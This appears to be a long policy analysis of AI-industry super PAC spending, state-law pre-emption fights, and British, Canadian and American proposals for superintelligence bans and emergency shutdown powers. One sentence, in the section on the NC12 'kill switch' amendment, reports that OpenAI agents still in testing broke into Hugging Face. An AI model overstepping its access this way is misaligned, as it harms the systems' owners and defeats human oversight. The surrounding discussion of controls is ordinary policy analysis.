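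Former staff of Targeted Victory, a Republican consultancy, hold several senior posts in the AI industry's campaign. Zac Moffatt, who co-founded the consultancy, runs Leading the Future with Josh Vlasto, who has worked for prominent Democrats and also speaks for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network. Nathan Leamer, the head of Build American AI, is a former vice-president of Targeted Victory. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* traces these connections and argues that the AI campaign copies many of crypto's tactics. For example, Stand With Crypto, which was run by a Targeted Victory vice-president, scored candidates on their support for the crypto industry, and Build American AI now has a questionnaire that asks candidates for their views on AI policy.

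Because the network and the consultancy share staff, people experienced in persuasion choose the network's messages, though the consultancy itself may not write them. In 2022 the Washington Post reported that Meta had hired Targeted Victory, allegedly to turn the public against TikTok.

### China, jobs, the patchwork and the "doomers"

Moffatt and Vlasto combined several frames in a 2025 statement to the Wall Street Journal. They described a "vast force" that wanted to slow AI down, stop American workers from benefiting from it and "erect a patchwork of regulation". The "patchwork" refers to differing state laws that a company selling nationwide would have to follow.

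The industry can use the China frame against almost any objection, because it replaces the question of whether AI is safe with that of who should control it. In Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Vlasto listed children's safety, privacy, intellectual property and jobs, then asked who should be in charge: "The United States or China?" A few days later, Build American AI began running 30-second ads urging policymakers to protect children, jobs and intellectual property by legislating AI standards.

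Jobs and children were also the strongest themes in the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues. Build American AI offered legislation as the answer to those worries rather than disputing them. Campaigners who make a legislator worry about children therefore can't be sure she will choose audits or a pause over a bill the industry prefers.

Leading the Future also believes that wider use of AI helps counter "AI-doomer" sentiment in public surveys, according to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky*. People who use AI every day may well like it more, but that would be partly because people who dislike AI avoid it. Calling people "doomers" also groups those who expect extinction with those who fear for their jobs, and doesn't address either concern.

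The patchwork argument would hardly apply to a moratorium, since a national halt would bind companies equally in every state. Opponents would have to rely on competition with China and on the jobs or medicines that might be lost. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, quotes Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, who said after the midterms that "beat China" had failed to resonate where it needed to. She was explaining a heavy defeat that had many causes, but she had no obvious interest in criticizing her own side's argument. The frame may work better with legislators. In Schiff and Schiff's trial, offices engaged as much with emails about competition with China as with emails about ethics.

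### Published polls and private tests

In spring 2026 Leading the Future released an online poll of 1,000 registered voters by RMG Research. In the poll, 52% expected AI to have a positive impact and 36% a negative one. Among Republicans, 60% expected a positive impact.

That November, two-thirds of voters told NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, according to a Bloomberg article republished by NDTV Profit. The negative share was about 30 points higher than in the spring, and chance would explain only about three points with 1,000 respondents. Even if everyone who chose neither answer in the spring had turned negative, the share would have reached only 48%. Opinion may have soured over a summer of AI accidents and arguments about data centres. The two pollsters also questioned different groups of people, and the spring poll's phrase "positive impact" is vaguer than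 a comparison of harm and good. Neither poll measured support for a moratorium, which a voter could want even while expecting AI to do good.

Public Citizen, which campaigns for regulation, published its own polling memo, which reports that voters of both parties distrust AI and want stronger rules. A survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation provides better evidence on the industry's arguments. In the summer of 2025, researchers asked 1,202 adults about requiring AI programs to pass a government test before they make decisions that shape people's lives, such as those in hiring or health care. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against such rules convincing, including the argument that so much caution would hurt innovation, but the researchers concluded that people were more wary of unconstrained AI than of government regulation. An industry that tested its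 arguments one at a time would therefore get encouraging scores but could still lose the debate.

In its dial tests of summer 2026, Engagious also played participants a "techno-optimistic" script against regulation. Many didn't believe its promises about health, longevity, food production and the economy, or that AI would solve its own energy problem. They also did not see AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. But Engagious was looking for a message in favour of guardrails, so it had an incentive to write that script more carefully than the opposing one. China came up mainly among conservatives. Some conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself, though most of them supported a binding international agreement, which is close to what PauseAI and ControlAI propose. This suggests that messages about China can lead people to support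 a treaty as well as a race.

Leading the Future appears not to have published any message tests of its own. Political consultants usually run such tests but have no reason to show their opponents the results, so outsiders can see only the messages the network chose to use.

### Why election ads leave out AI

The Texas Tribune found that most ads by AI-linked super PACs did not mention AI, and pointed to polls in which most voters are sceptical of AI and don't want data centres near them. Before the Texas primary of March 2026, American Mission called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and praised his support for technology investment to "defeat China". Its ad for another Republican, Jessica Steinmann, promised that she would "promote and advance American innovation", back the police and make life more affordable.

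AI's unpopularity can't fully explain why industry groups are discreet about it, because groups that favour regulation are too. Public First's affiliates, for example, are called Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC, names that don't mention AI. An election ad has to win votes for a candidate, and a Republican primary voter may care more about a candidate's loyalty to Trump than about AI policy.

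Voters hear about policing in the ads, but the candidate knows that the AI industry paid for them. American Mission supplied nearly half of all ad spending on Gober's behalf in the primary. Ian Vandewalker, who studies money in politics at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Tribune that candidates usually notice who is spending to help them, and that policymakers in general may fear angering an industry that is likely to spend again.

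With this approach, a member who won on crime and prices has no mandate from voters to loosen AI rules and hasn't promised them to do so. The results also don't show whether the industry's arguments persuade anyone, because voters never heard them. One exception was in the Kansas Senate race, where a conservative group, Alliance for a Better Future, ran an ad that promoted AI and warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit". The Republican it supported lost.

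### From a ten-year freeze to a federal floor

The industry made its patchwork argument most openly in the campaign for a federal moratorium on state AI laws. The idea was less unpopular among senators than the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against it in July 2025 suggests. James Steyer of Common Sense Media had argued that the moratorium didn't belong in a budget bill, and a senator could agree with him and still support pre-emption in a separate law. Steyer also objected to the policy itself, because states would lose their rules before Congress had put any federal protections in place.

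Supporters of pre-emption then tried other routes, and in Congress they asked for less each time.

| Date | Proposal | What states would lose |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Provision in the budget bill | Enforcement of their AI laws for ten years |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Some broadband money, if their AI laws were "onerous" |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a discussion draft | Power to regulate AI for three years |
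| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Power to put new duties on the largest developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting |
| November 2026 | Planned rewrite of the FRONTIER Act | Only laws weaker than the federal one |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote both of the 2026 bills. Their June draft would also have put existing federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

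Demand Progress and more than 130 other groups rejected the argument that state AI laws form a patchwork. They wrote that states had passed very few regulatory laws and had deliberately made them consistent, so Congress would be freezing that work because of "a patchwork that has not materialized", according to Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*. In a letter, 203 state legislators from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the freeze in court to get state measures struck down.

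Broadband Breakfast reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131. That is a lot of new laws for a small company to follow in one year. But a count of all AI laws may include many that put no duties on developers, which would explain why the association and its opponents describe the same laws so differently.

The association's president, Matt Schruers, gave a more concrete example in a debate on 1 December 2026. Some laws require websites to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal information needed to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a real difficulty for websites, but it has little to do with the safety of the most powerful models.

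The association also estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that its chief economist expects because companies would adopt AI faster. Nearly all of the saving therefore depends on the association's own assumptions about how much pre-emption would speed up adoption.

The White House has also pressured states directly. In February 2026 it told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who wanted large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but failed in the Senate. Fiefia then challenged a sitting senator in a Republican primary and won 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).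 In the December debate he said "three years is a lifetime in AI". Congress has taken more than three years to pass many laws, so a freeze of that length could expire before any federal rules replaced the ones it suspended.

Other opponents questioned who has the power to override state laws. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, argued that the president can't cancel them by executive order. Broadband Breakfast reports that EPIC raised the same objection in July 2026, when the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules already override some state laws.

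Trahan's planned rewrite would create a federal "floor" that states could exceed, so companies might still face different rules in different states. But a strict national standard would be just as uniform as a lenient one, and Butler proposed that Congress match the strongest protections that any state has passed. Schruers said that the objective was a harmonised national approach, not pre-emption "for its own sake". His members' response to Butler's proposal would be a good test of that claim.

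### Meetings with British ministers

In Britain, AI companies have had frequent access to the ministers who decide which bills the government introduces. lgonza and a co-author, allies of ControlAI who evaluated its parliamentary campaign, searched official records from October 2024 to December 2025 and found at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters. Of these, 314, or about five a week, were at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI. ControlAI had no documented meetings with that department's ministers and about one elsewhere in government.

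At the lead department, the evaluators count 8.7 industry voices for every one from outside the industry. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for everyone outside the industry. Dividing the industry total of 314 by 28 gives about 11 to one, so the evaluators must have calculated their ratio another way. Twelve AI organisations also hired outside lobbyists, and Meta and Microsoft used three firms each.

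The evaluators acknowledge several of the count's limits. Meeting companies is part of a minister's job, and an AI-related meeting could be about a new office or a government contract rather than regulation. The records omit informal contact, so the true imbalance could be larger or smaller. They also omit meetings with ordinary MPs, so ControlAI's 160 briefings don't appear. The figure of 530 meetings to about one therefore describes access to ministers, whom ControlAI mostly did not target. The government's refusal to back a superintelligence ban is consistent with hearing mainly from companies, but ministers who hoped AI would bring investment might have refused anyway.

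### Two networks that both accept AI development

In the 2026 midterms, two networks with money from AI companies or their leaders spent heavily to influence Congress. The table's totals and results come from Bloomberg's post-election report.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main demand | Light national rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards, with states free to regulate |
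| Large donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife | Anthropic, $20 million to the network's nonprofit; Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Those totals add up to at least $117 million. Molly White, a writer who tracks technology companies' political spending, counted only $79 million from AI super PACs, spread over 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Much of the gap is probably due to differences in what each count covers. For instance, Leading the Future also spent more than $2 million on the Florida governor's race, and a network's total may include issue advertising. The records may also be incomplete. According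 to an analysis by The Intercept, reported in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

Other industries and donors spent more. Fairshake spent $166 million, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million. Meta has its own super PACs in Texas and California and backs another with Google, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

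*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave its money on condition that Public First would not use it for elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, because a donation for public education frees other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic also competes with OpenAI, whose president helps fund the rival network. White told Michigan Public that the conflict between the networks "really mirrors the corporate competition" between the two companies.

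Public First does not appear to campaign for a moratorium. According to The Texas Tribune, the priorities listed on the group's website include state authority over AI, protection for whistleblowers and a requirement that companies notify the authorities beforehand about their advanced systems. All of these would let development continue. The two networks agree on some guardrails, such as protecting children online, according to an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office. Their main dispute is whether federal law should override state law. A victory for Public First is therefore good news for people who want safety rules, but it is weak evidence about support for halting AI.

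### The New York primary

The largest contest between the networks was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, Public First spent about $15 million for him, and he came second to Micah Lasher.

Bores's defeat can't show that the district's voters opposed AI regulation, because they chose between two candidates who supported it, though Leading the Future's supporters could call it proof that writing an AI law is dangerous for a politician. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reports that Lasher had co-sponsored Bores's AI law, campaigned on AI safety and supported a moratorium on building data centres.

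Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety, argues that the attack backfired. Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future intervened, and Calvin credits the backlash with bringing him within a few thousand votes of winning. But Public First, which backed Bores, outspent his opponents by nearly two to one, so its advertising may have helped him as much as any backlash did.

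*The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) gives a more general reason why the attack failed to frighten people. Leading the Future copied Fairshake, which spent $40 million in 2024 to defeat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator critical of crypto. Piper argues that Fairshake's approach worked because few voters cared about crypto, whereas voters increasingly care about AI.

The November results make her explanation harder to judge. Brown ran again in Ohio and won, although the crypto industry spent more than $64 million trying to stop him. If the same method failed for crypto, the salience of AI can't be the only reason it failed for Leading the Future. But Brown made data centres an issue in the campaign, and his voters may also have been reacting to them.

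The network lost support because of the fight. Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million after pressure from OpenAI's employees. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October he would not give again. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

In New York, opponents spent $8 million against Bores, but Public First spent even more supporting him because his proposals suited it. A legislator who sponsored a moratorium could expect the same opponents but could not count on similar support.

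### South Carolina and the exit poll

Leading the Future had mostly avoided close races in the general election. Sledge found that by late October, AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Leading the Future's network spent the most on such a race in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, according to Stan. Bloomberg puts the figure at more than $4.1 million.

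Graham lost with 46.5% of the vote in a state that Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier. Her opponent, Democrat Annie Andrews, had called her "Data Center Darline" and promised to protect children online. Brad Carson, who leads Public First with a Republican colleague, took the result as proof that "being pro-data center can't help you".

Graham's defeat is weak evidence about the effect of AI money. Democrats also won Senate seats in Texas, Iowa and Kansas that night, so she might have lost even without that money or any argument over data centres. Some of the support also came because she was already in trouble. Miller and colleagues write that one of the super PACs stepped in during the final weeks, as the seat looked increasingly at risk. When donors help struggling candidates, spending will be correlated with defeat even if the advertisements win votes.

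In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Voters could call several other issues crucial too, so the answers don't show how many would have voted differently if the candidates had swapped positions on AI. Politicians will probably still take notice. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, said that members of Congress would fear opposing voters on AI more than they feared the industry's money.

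A few Democrats brought up extinction. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said in his victory speech that "tech titans build bunkers" while warning that their own AI risks human extinction. He was directing anger at the people who build AI, and Social Change Lab found that anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action. But he had won decisively on many issues, so the speech doesn't show whether that message works.

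### What the win rates leave out

Leading the Future won 41 of its 48 races, and Public First won ten of 17. The difference comes largely from the kinds of race each network entered. Leading the Future spread its money across many safe seats, an average of about $1.1 million per candidate if its whole budget had gone to candidates. Public First backed fewer candidates, at an average of about $3.7 million each.

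Suppose that 40 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates each had a 95% chance of winning without any help, and the other eight had an even chance. The expected number of winners is:

40 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.5 = 42

The network could therefore have reported 41 wins even if every winner would have won without its support. Two of its races were still undecided when Bloomberg counted. Similarly, ten wins from 17 is about what Public First could expect if each of its candidates had a 60% chance of winning without its support.

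A network can also improve its win rate by waiting until a candidate is clearly ahead. In a Republican primary in west Texas, American Mission stayed out of the first round, in which Tom Sell won 40%, more than double any rival's share. It then spent about $579,000 supporting him in the opening weeks of the runoff. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) describes how such groups back near-certain winners to buy or reward loyalty and to raise their success rates.

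White's own tally also needs to be read with care. In the 12 competitive races that had been decided when she wrote, crypto and AI groups had spent $74.7 million on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones. More than $64 million of the losing money was spending by crypto groups in Ohio. Without that race, the losing total is less than $11 million, some of which also came from crypto groups.

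The Democratic wave helps explain the results as much as the choice of seats does. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Most Republicans supported by either network in the closest races lost. Public First's Democrats did better than its Republicans, and Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future, kept his seat in a contested Florida district. Knowing a candidate's party would have helped predict these results at least as well as knowing which network paid for the ads.

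In UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, Leading the Future says it concentrated on primaries because money does more there to make candidates known and to shape their approach to AI. That is plausible, since few people vote in primaries and many candidates start out unknown to those voters. A fair test would compare the primary candidates the network backed with similar candidates it spent nothing on.

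### Whether money changes positions

Researchers interviewed by The Texas Tribune disagreed about how election spending leads to votes the industry wants. Paul Jorgensen of the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley said the money would "absolutely" influence Congress's decisions. Brian Roberts of the University of Texas at Austin thinks the super PACs mainly pick candidates who already agree with them, a strategy he calls electing "kindred spirits". If he is right, a legislator's vote for pre-emption would reflect a view she already held before the super PACs spent money to elect her.

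Some of the candidates Leading the Future backed have already disappointed it. Byron Donalds won the Florida governorship with more than $2 million of its support and supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, a Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails after he won and said that AI "could also destroy our kids". Donalds's case suggests that the industry can't simply buy positions, though one governor isn't enough to establish this.

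To find out whether spending changes positions, researchers would need a record of what legislators thought beforehand. Build American AI's questionnaire could supply one if the group published the answers. They could then compare changes over time:

effect of support = change among legislators who received money − change among similar legislators who did not

If support for pre-emption rose from 30% to 45% among the first group and from 30% to 40% among the second, the money would account for five points of the first group's 15-point rise. Even this comparison could mislead, because a network might choose people it expects to change their minds.

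It would also miss intimidation, the effect that critics fear most. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of technology companies, thinks Leading the Future wanted to scare legislators into avoiding AI safety altogether. If so, legislators who received nothing would be frightened too, and their silence would not show up as a difference between the groups. Researchers could check whether state legislators, particularly those planning to run for Congress, introduced fewer AI bills after the attack on Bores began. They could also compare drafts of bills. Shortly after Think Big's first ads against Bores, Transformer reported that New York's governor was considering weakening his bill. The timing is consistent with intimidation, but direct lobbying by companies could also explain it.

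Blocking a law takes much less influence than passing one. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. With 56 Democrats and 44 Republicans, a moratorium would need at least four Republican votes even if every Democrat supported it, and the president could still veto it. The 60-vote requirement also makes pre-emption harder for the industry, which would have to win over at least 16 Democrats.

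## What legislators have done: signatures, debates and bills

A limited search found no national legislature that has voted on an AI moratorium or a superintelligence ban. British, Canadian and American legislators have taken smaller steps, some requiring much more commitment than others.

Signing a statement takes a minute, and the signatory can later say that it meant something mild. A speech puts the legislator's own words on record, where opponents can find them. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, admitted in September 2026 that he had "at points held back, for fear of sounding alarmist", Common Dreams (2026) reported. A debate or hearing takes parliamentary time, and in a British debate a minister has to reply. Tabling an amendment commits a legislator to exact wording, and a bill requires the text of a whole law. A vote puts pressure on members who would rather say nothing,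 but none of these steps binds a company unless it results in a law.

This order is approximate, because a backbencher who introduces a bill that nobody expects to pass may risk less than one who votes against her party on a minor amendment.

| Act | United Kingdom | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | 125 for regulation, over 70 for a ban | More than 30 | No total published |
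| Speech | MPs and peers from several parties | None found | Sanders, Casar and others |
| Debate or hearing | Commons debate, December 2025; two Lords debates, January 2026 | A series of hearings | None found on a ban |
| Amendment | NC12, on emergency shutdowns | None found | None found |
| Bill | Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, September 2026 | None found | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 |
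| Vote or law | None found | None found | None found |

### Two debates in the House of Lords

On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax, a Conservative peer, opened a debate on keeping advanced AI under control. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), he asked the government to acknowledge publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, to prevent its development in the UK and to champion an international ban. Twelve peers spoke besides the minister. Only Fairfax and another Conservative, Lord Goldsmith, explicitly asked for a prohibition, though Baroness Cass agreed with almost everything Fairfax had said. Others spoke about chatbots that harm children, Britain's dependence on American suppliers or the risk of power cuts.

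Three weeks later Lord Hunt, the Labour peer who wants an international pause, asked the government whether it planned to propose a moratorium. Parallel Parliament (2026) records that ten peers took part besides the government's own speakers. Five supported a moratorium or a ban and four opposed the idea. The tenth, the Conservative Baroness Neville-Jones, thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not regulate AI while Donald Trump was president.

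Both parties were divided. Hunt's Labour colleague Lord Stevenson hoped the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence. Lord Markham, a Conservative, rejected a unilateral moratorium, although two of his party colleagues had just asked for a ban. This is roughly what Jacobson and colleagues' work on state legislators would predict for a new problem on which neither party has a long-standing position.

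Neither debate could end in a vote, but ministers had to give reasons for refusing. Baroness Lloyd said that existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use, because they understand the risks in their own sectors. She also argued that Britain would be safest if it was competitive in AI. Lord Leong, who answered the first debate, said it was hard to know whether to regulate the infrastructure, the data, the model or its use, and that a single AI bill might miss something.

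The debates did not visibly change the government's position. Lloyd had already said in a written answer in November 2025 that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" and that existing rules applied to AI (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). On 3 February 2026, after both debates, Leong told Baroness Berger that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). But he promised to legislate only "where necessary" and without stifling innovation (Parallel Parliament, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026).

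Peers repeated the campaign's wording in the chamber. García Martínez, the former ControlAI advisor, told legislators that AI is "grown, not built". Baroness Foster made the same point in the first debate and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, in the second. Goldsmith and Clement-Jones both quoted the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive that people understand perhaps 3% of how AI systems work, which volunteers also learn to repeat. Goldsmith worried about being "left scrambling for retroactive solutions", and Foster, three weeks later, about being "caught scrambling with retroactive fixes". These similarities suggest that the speakers drew on the same briefing material. They don't show that the briefings changed anyone's mind, since peers who were already worried could have used the same wording.

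### Hearings in Canada

ControlAI says its work led to a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament on AI risk and superintelligence. It names seven witnesses, including Miotti and a colleague from ControlAI, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. At least five of the seven work for organisations that want to halt or prohibit some AI development. The full witness list may be more balanced, because ControlAI had a reason to mention its allies.

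Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights has also questioned Roman Yampolskiy, a prominent AI safety researcher. Legislators at a hearing can press a witness on weak points, which is harder in a debate where each speaker has four minutes. But they can attend a hearing without committing themselves. And if all the witnesses agree, nobody in the room is likely to argue the opposing case well.

### An emergency switch for data centres

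By March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel had tabled *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, an amendment to a government cyber security bill. Its parliamentary page lists 11 co-sponsors: seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one member of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, and the independent Iqbal Mohamed, who had opened the Commons debate in December.

The amendment, known as NC12, would let a minister shut down a data centre or an AI system in an emergency. The power would apply only if an important computer network had been compromised, an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise, and the result posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services or severe harm to human life. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days, and operators could challenge some enforcement measures in the High Court. Data centres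 used for AI would have to install the necessary equipment and rehearse shutdowns.

The amendment is much weaker than a moratorium, because a company could train any model until an emergency began. Miotti claimed that it would also help if the government believed someone was developing superintelligence in Britain, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. That is doubtful, because the amendment covers AI that a company has made available to many people in the UK or to essential services. It might not apply to unreleased systems, such as the OpenAI agents that were still being tested when they broke into Hugging Face that July.

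ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes NC12 as possibly the first legal definition of superintelligence. The term appears only in a list of subjects that ministers would have to report on every six months, and listing it there would not restrict superintelligence.

When MPs debated the cyber security bill on 16 June 2026, Sobel spoke about the importance of data centres, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). MPs voted on three amendments that day. One, which would have required a strategy for reducing reliance on foreign technology, lost by 255 votes to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). A search found no record of a vote on NC12, which the government had not endorsed. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*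 (2026) shows that by August the bill had reached the House of Lords and peers were still tabling amendments, so a supporter could propose the clause again.

### The British bill

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. ControlAI had drafted it and announced it the day before, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). It is a private member's bill, so an individual MP proposed it rather than the government. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that such bills rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time and often lack government support. MPs often use them to draw attention to an issue. The government has declined to back this one, and the search found no later debate or vote on it.

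Sobel presented the ban as a matter of sovereignty. He described superintelligence as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and said Britain needed to "take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union. The parts of his speech that Pinsent Masons quotes don't mention extinction, though ControlAI urges its allies to be frank about it. Arguing from national security may suit MPs better, since protecting the country is already part of their job.

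The penalties in ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* are severe. An individual who intentionally or recklessly developed superintelligence could go to prison for life. The maximum fine for a company would be:

maximum fine = the larger of £18 million and 10% of worldwide annual turnover

The second figure is larger for any company with a turnover above £180 million. A court would also have to confiscate the models and, unless they were needed as evidence, order their destruction.

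The draft also covers AI systems that fall well short of superintelligence. It lists four "precursor skills" that would bring a system closer to it: breaking into computer networks, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as weapons. Each counts only if the AI can do it without meaningful human direction. Work designed to materially improve one of these skills would count as helping to develop superintelligence, and good intentions would be no defence. A security firm might therefore commit an offence by training an AI agent to break into networks to test their defences.

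Another clause would ban automated AI research if the AI system shaped the direction or methods of the work and no person had approved them before each main stage.

The draft combines a ban on superintelligence with something close to a moratorium on improving four abilities. Miotti says that a ban is "not about AI in general", and most everyday uses would remain legal. But a legislator who had heard only about the ban would underestimate what AI companies would have to give up.

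### The American bill and the next Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. According to Common Dreams, the bill counts a system as superintelligence if it either exceeds human performance and capabilities across most domains or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, for instance by overthrowing the federal government. An AI that could design an unstoppable virus would meet the second test even if it were worse than people at most things.

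Advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment once the bill's pause had ended and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison, the Associated Press reported. Casar stressed that the bill also targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input.

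Sanders is an independent who usually votes with the Democrats, and Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The Associated Press named no Republican sponsor of the bill and reported that it was unlikely to pass. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it. One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

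Some Republicans have shown interest in the subject. Senator Marsha Blackburn was listed as a speaker, alongside Sanders, at a Future of Life Institute event on 15 September. Vice President J.D. Vance told AI companies "if you're building Frankenstein, stop", according to Miotti. Neither the listing nor the remark amounts to a commitment to a ban.

ControlAI has shown congressional offices of both parties a different draft, which would prohibit superintelligence but let other AI development continue. Miotti names no sponsor for it. A Republican might accept it more easily than the Sanders–Casar bill, which also includes a pause and a new federal department. Ahmed reports that members of both parties had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act by 30 July. Judging by its title, this bipartisan bill would create an emergency power like NC12.

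Sanders and Casar said their bill should be a top legislative priority if Democrats won back both houses in the November midterms. Democrats won both, according to the policy roundup by Lau and colleagues. Bills lapse at the end of each Congress, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it in January 2027. The search found no promise from Democratic leaders to put it to a vote.

Democrats also have easier options than a moratorium. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting her bill to set a federal minimum for AI safety rules. Two Democratic governors who may run for president in 2028 have also chosen regulation. Wes Moore of Maryland announced a regulatory plan, and Gavin Newsom of California ordered officials to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies.

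Trump could veto any ban that passed. The day before Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill, he told the UN General Assembly that he would not stifle AI, which he described as bigger than the Industrial Revolution. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said. He has also called the risks of AI a "hoax" and argued that the United States must beat China.

Those objections call for different replies. A president who worried mainly about China might accept a treaty that bound both countries, but one who thought the danger was invented would have no reason to negotiate. Sanders believes Trump is mainly concerned about the economic effects of a slowdown. Trump's speech was a clear refusal to restrain the industry, but he used the word "superintelligence" loosely, so the speech does not show that he had considered and rejected a ban on superintelligence alone.

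### The case against a ban

Opponents object that nobody has defined superintelligence well enough to prohibit it. Viscount Camrose, a Conservative, told the Lords that governments, companies and researchers use the term "artificial general intelligence" to mean a huge variety of things. He said that without an agreed definition, regulation would always lag behind the technology.

Hunt answered this kind of worry with a precedent from medicine that Baroness Harding, another Conservative, had raised. In the 1980s a committee led by Mary Warnock proposed a 14-day limit on experiments on human embryos. At the time scientists could keep embryos alive for only about two days, so Parliament could settle the limit before anyone could reach it. The precedent shows that lawmakers need not wait for a technology to arrive, but nobody has a measure of superintelligence as simple as counting days. ControlAI's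 draft would make ministers monitor computing power, which they could measure, but whether a system was a superintelligence would still depend on how dangerous it was.

Another objection to a moratorium is that a rival country would keep developing AI. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said that if "killer robots" were inevitable, he would rather they were American than Chinese. That argument assumes they are inevitable, which is the point in dispute, since a treaty would aim to stop anyone from building them.

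Markham made a more careful case in the Lords. North Korea has nuclear weapons, even though building them takes enriched uranium and the resources of a state. He argued that superintelligence would need much less and be easier to hide, and that whoever built it first would probably win everything. Goldsmith had already explained that such projects could be detected, because the most advanced AI depends on chips made with a small number of specialised machines and installed in massive data centres. As long as this remains true, a terrorist group could hardly train a leading model in secret. Markham's argument would be stronger if developers learned to train such models with far fewer chips.

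His objection also applies more to Sobel's bill than to the policy the Lords were debating. Hunt wanted an international moratorium, which would not be one-sided, but Sobel's bill would bind companies in Britain immediately while the government sought an agreement abroad. Leong had pointed out that American companies provide most of today's leading models, so a British ban alone would leave most of the danger in place.

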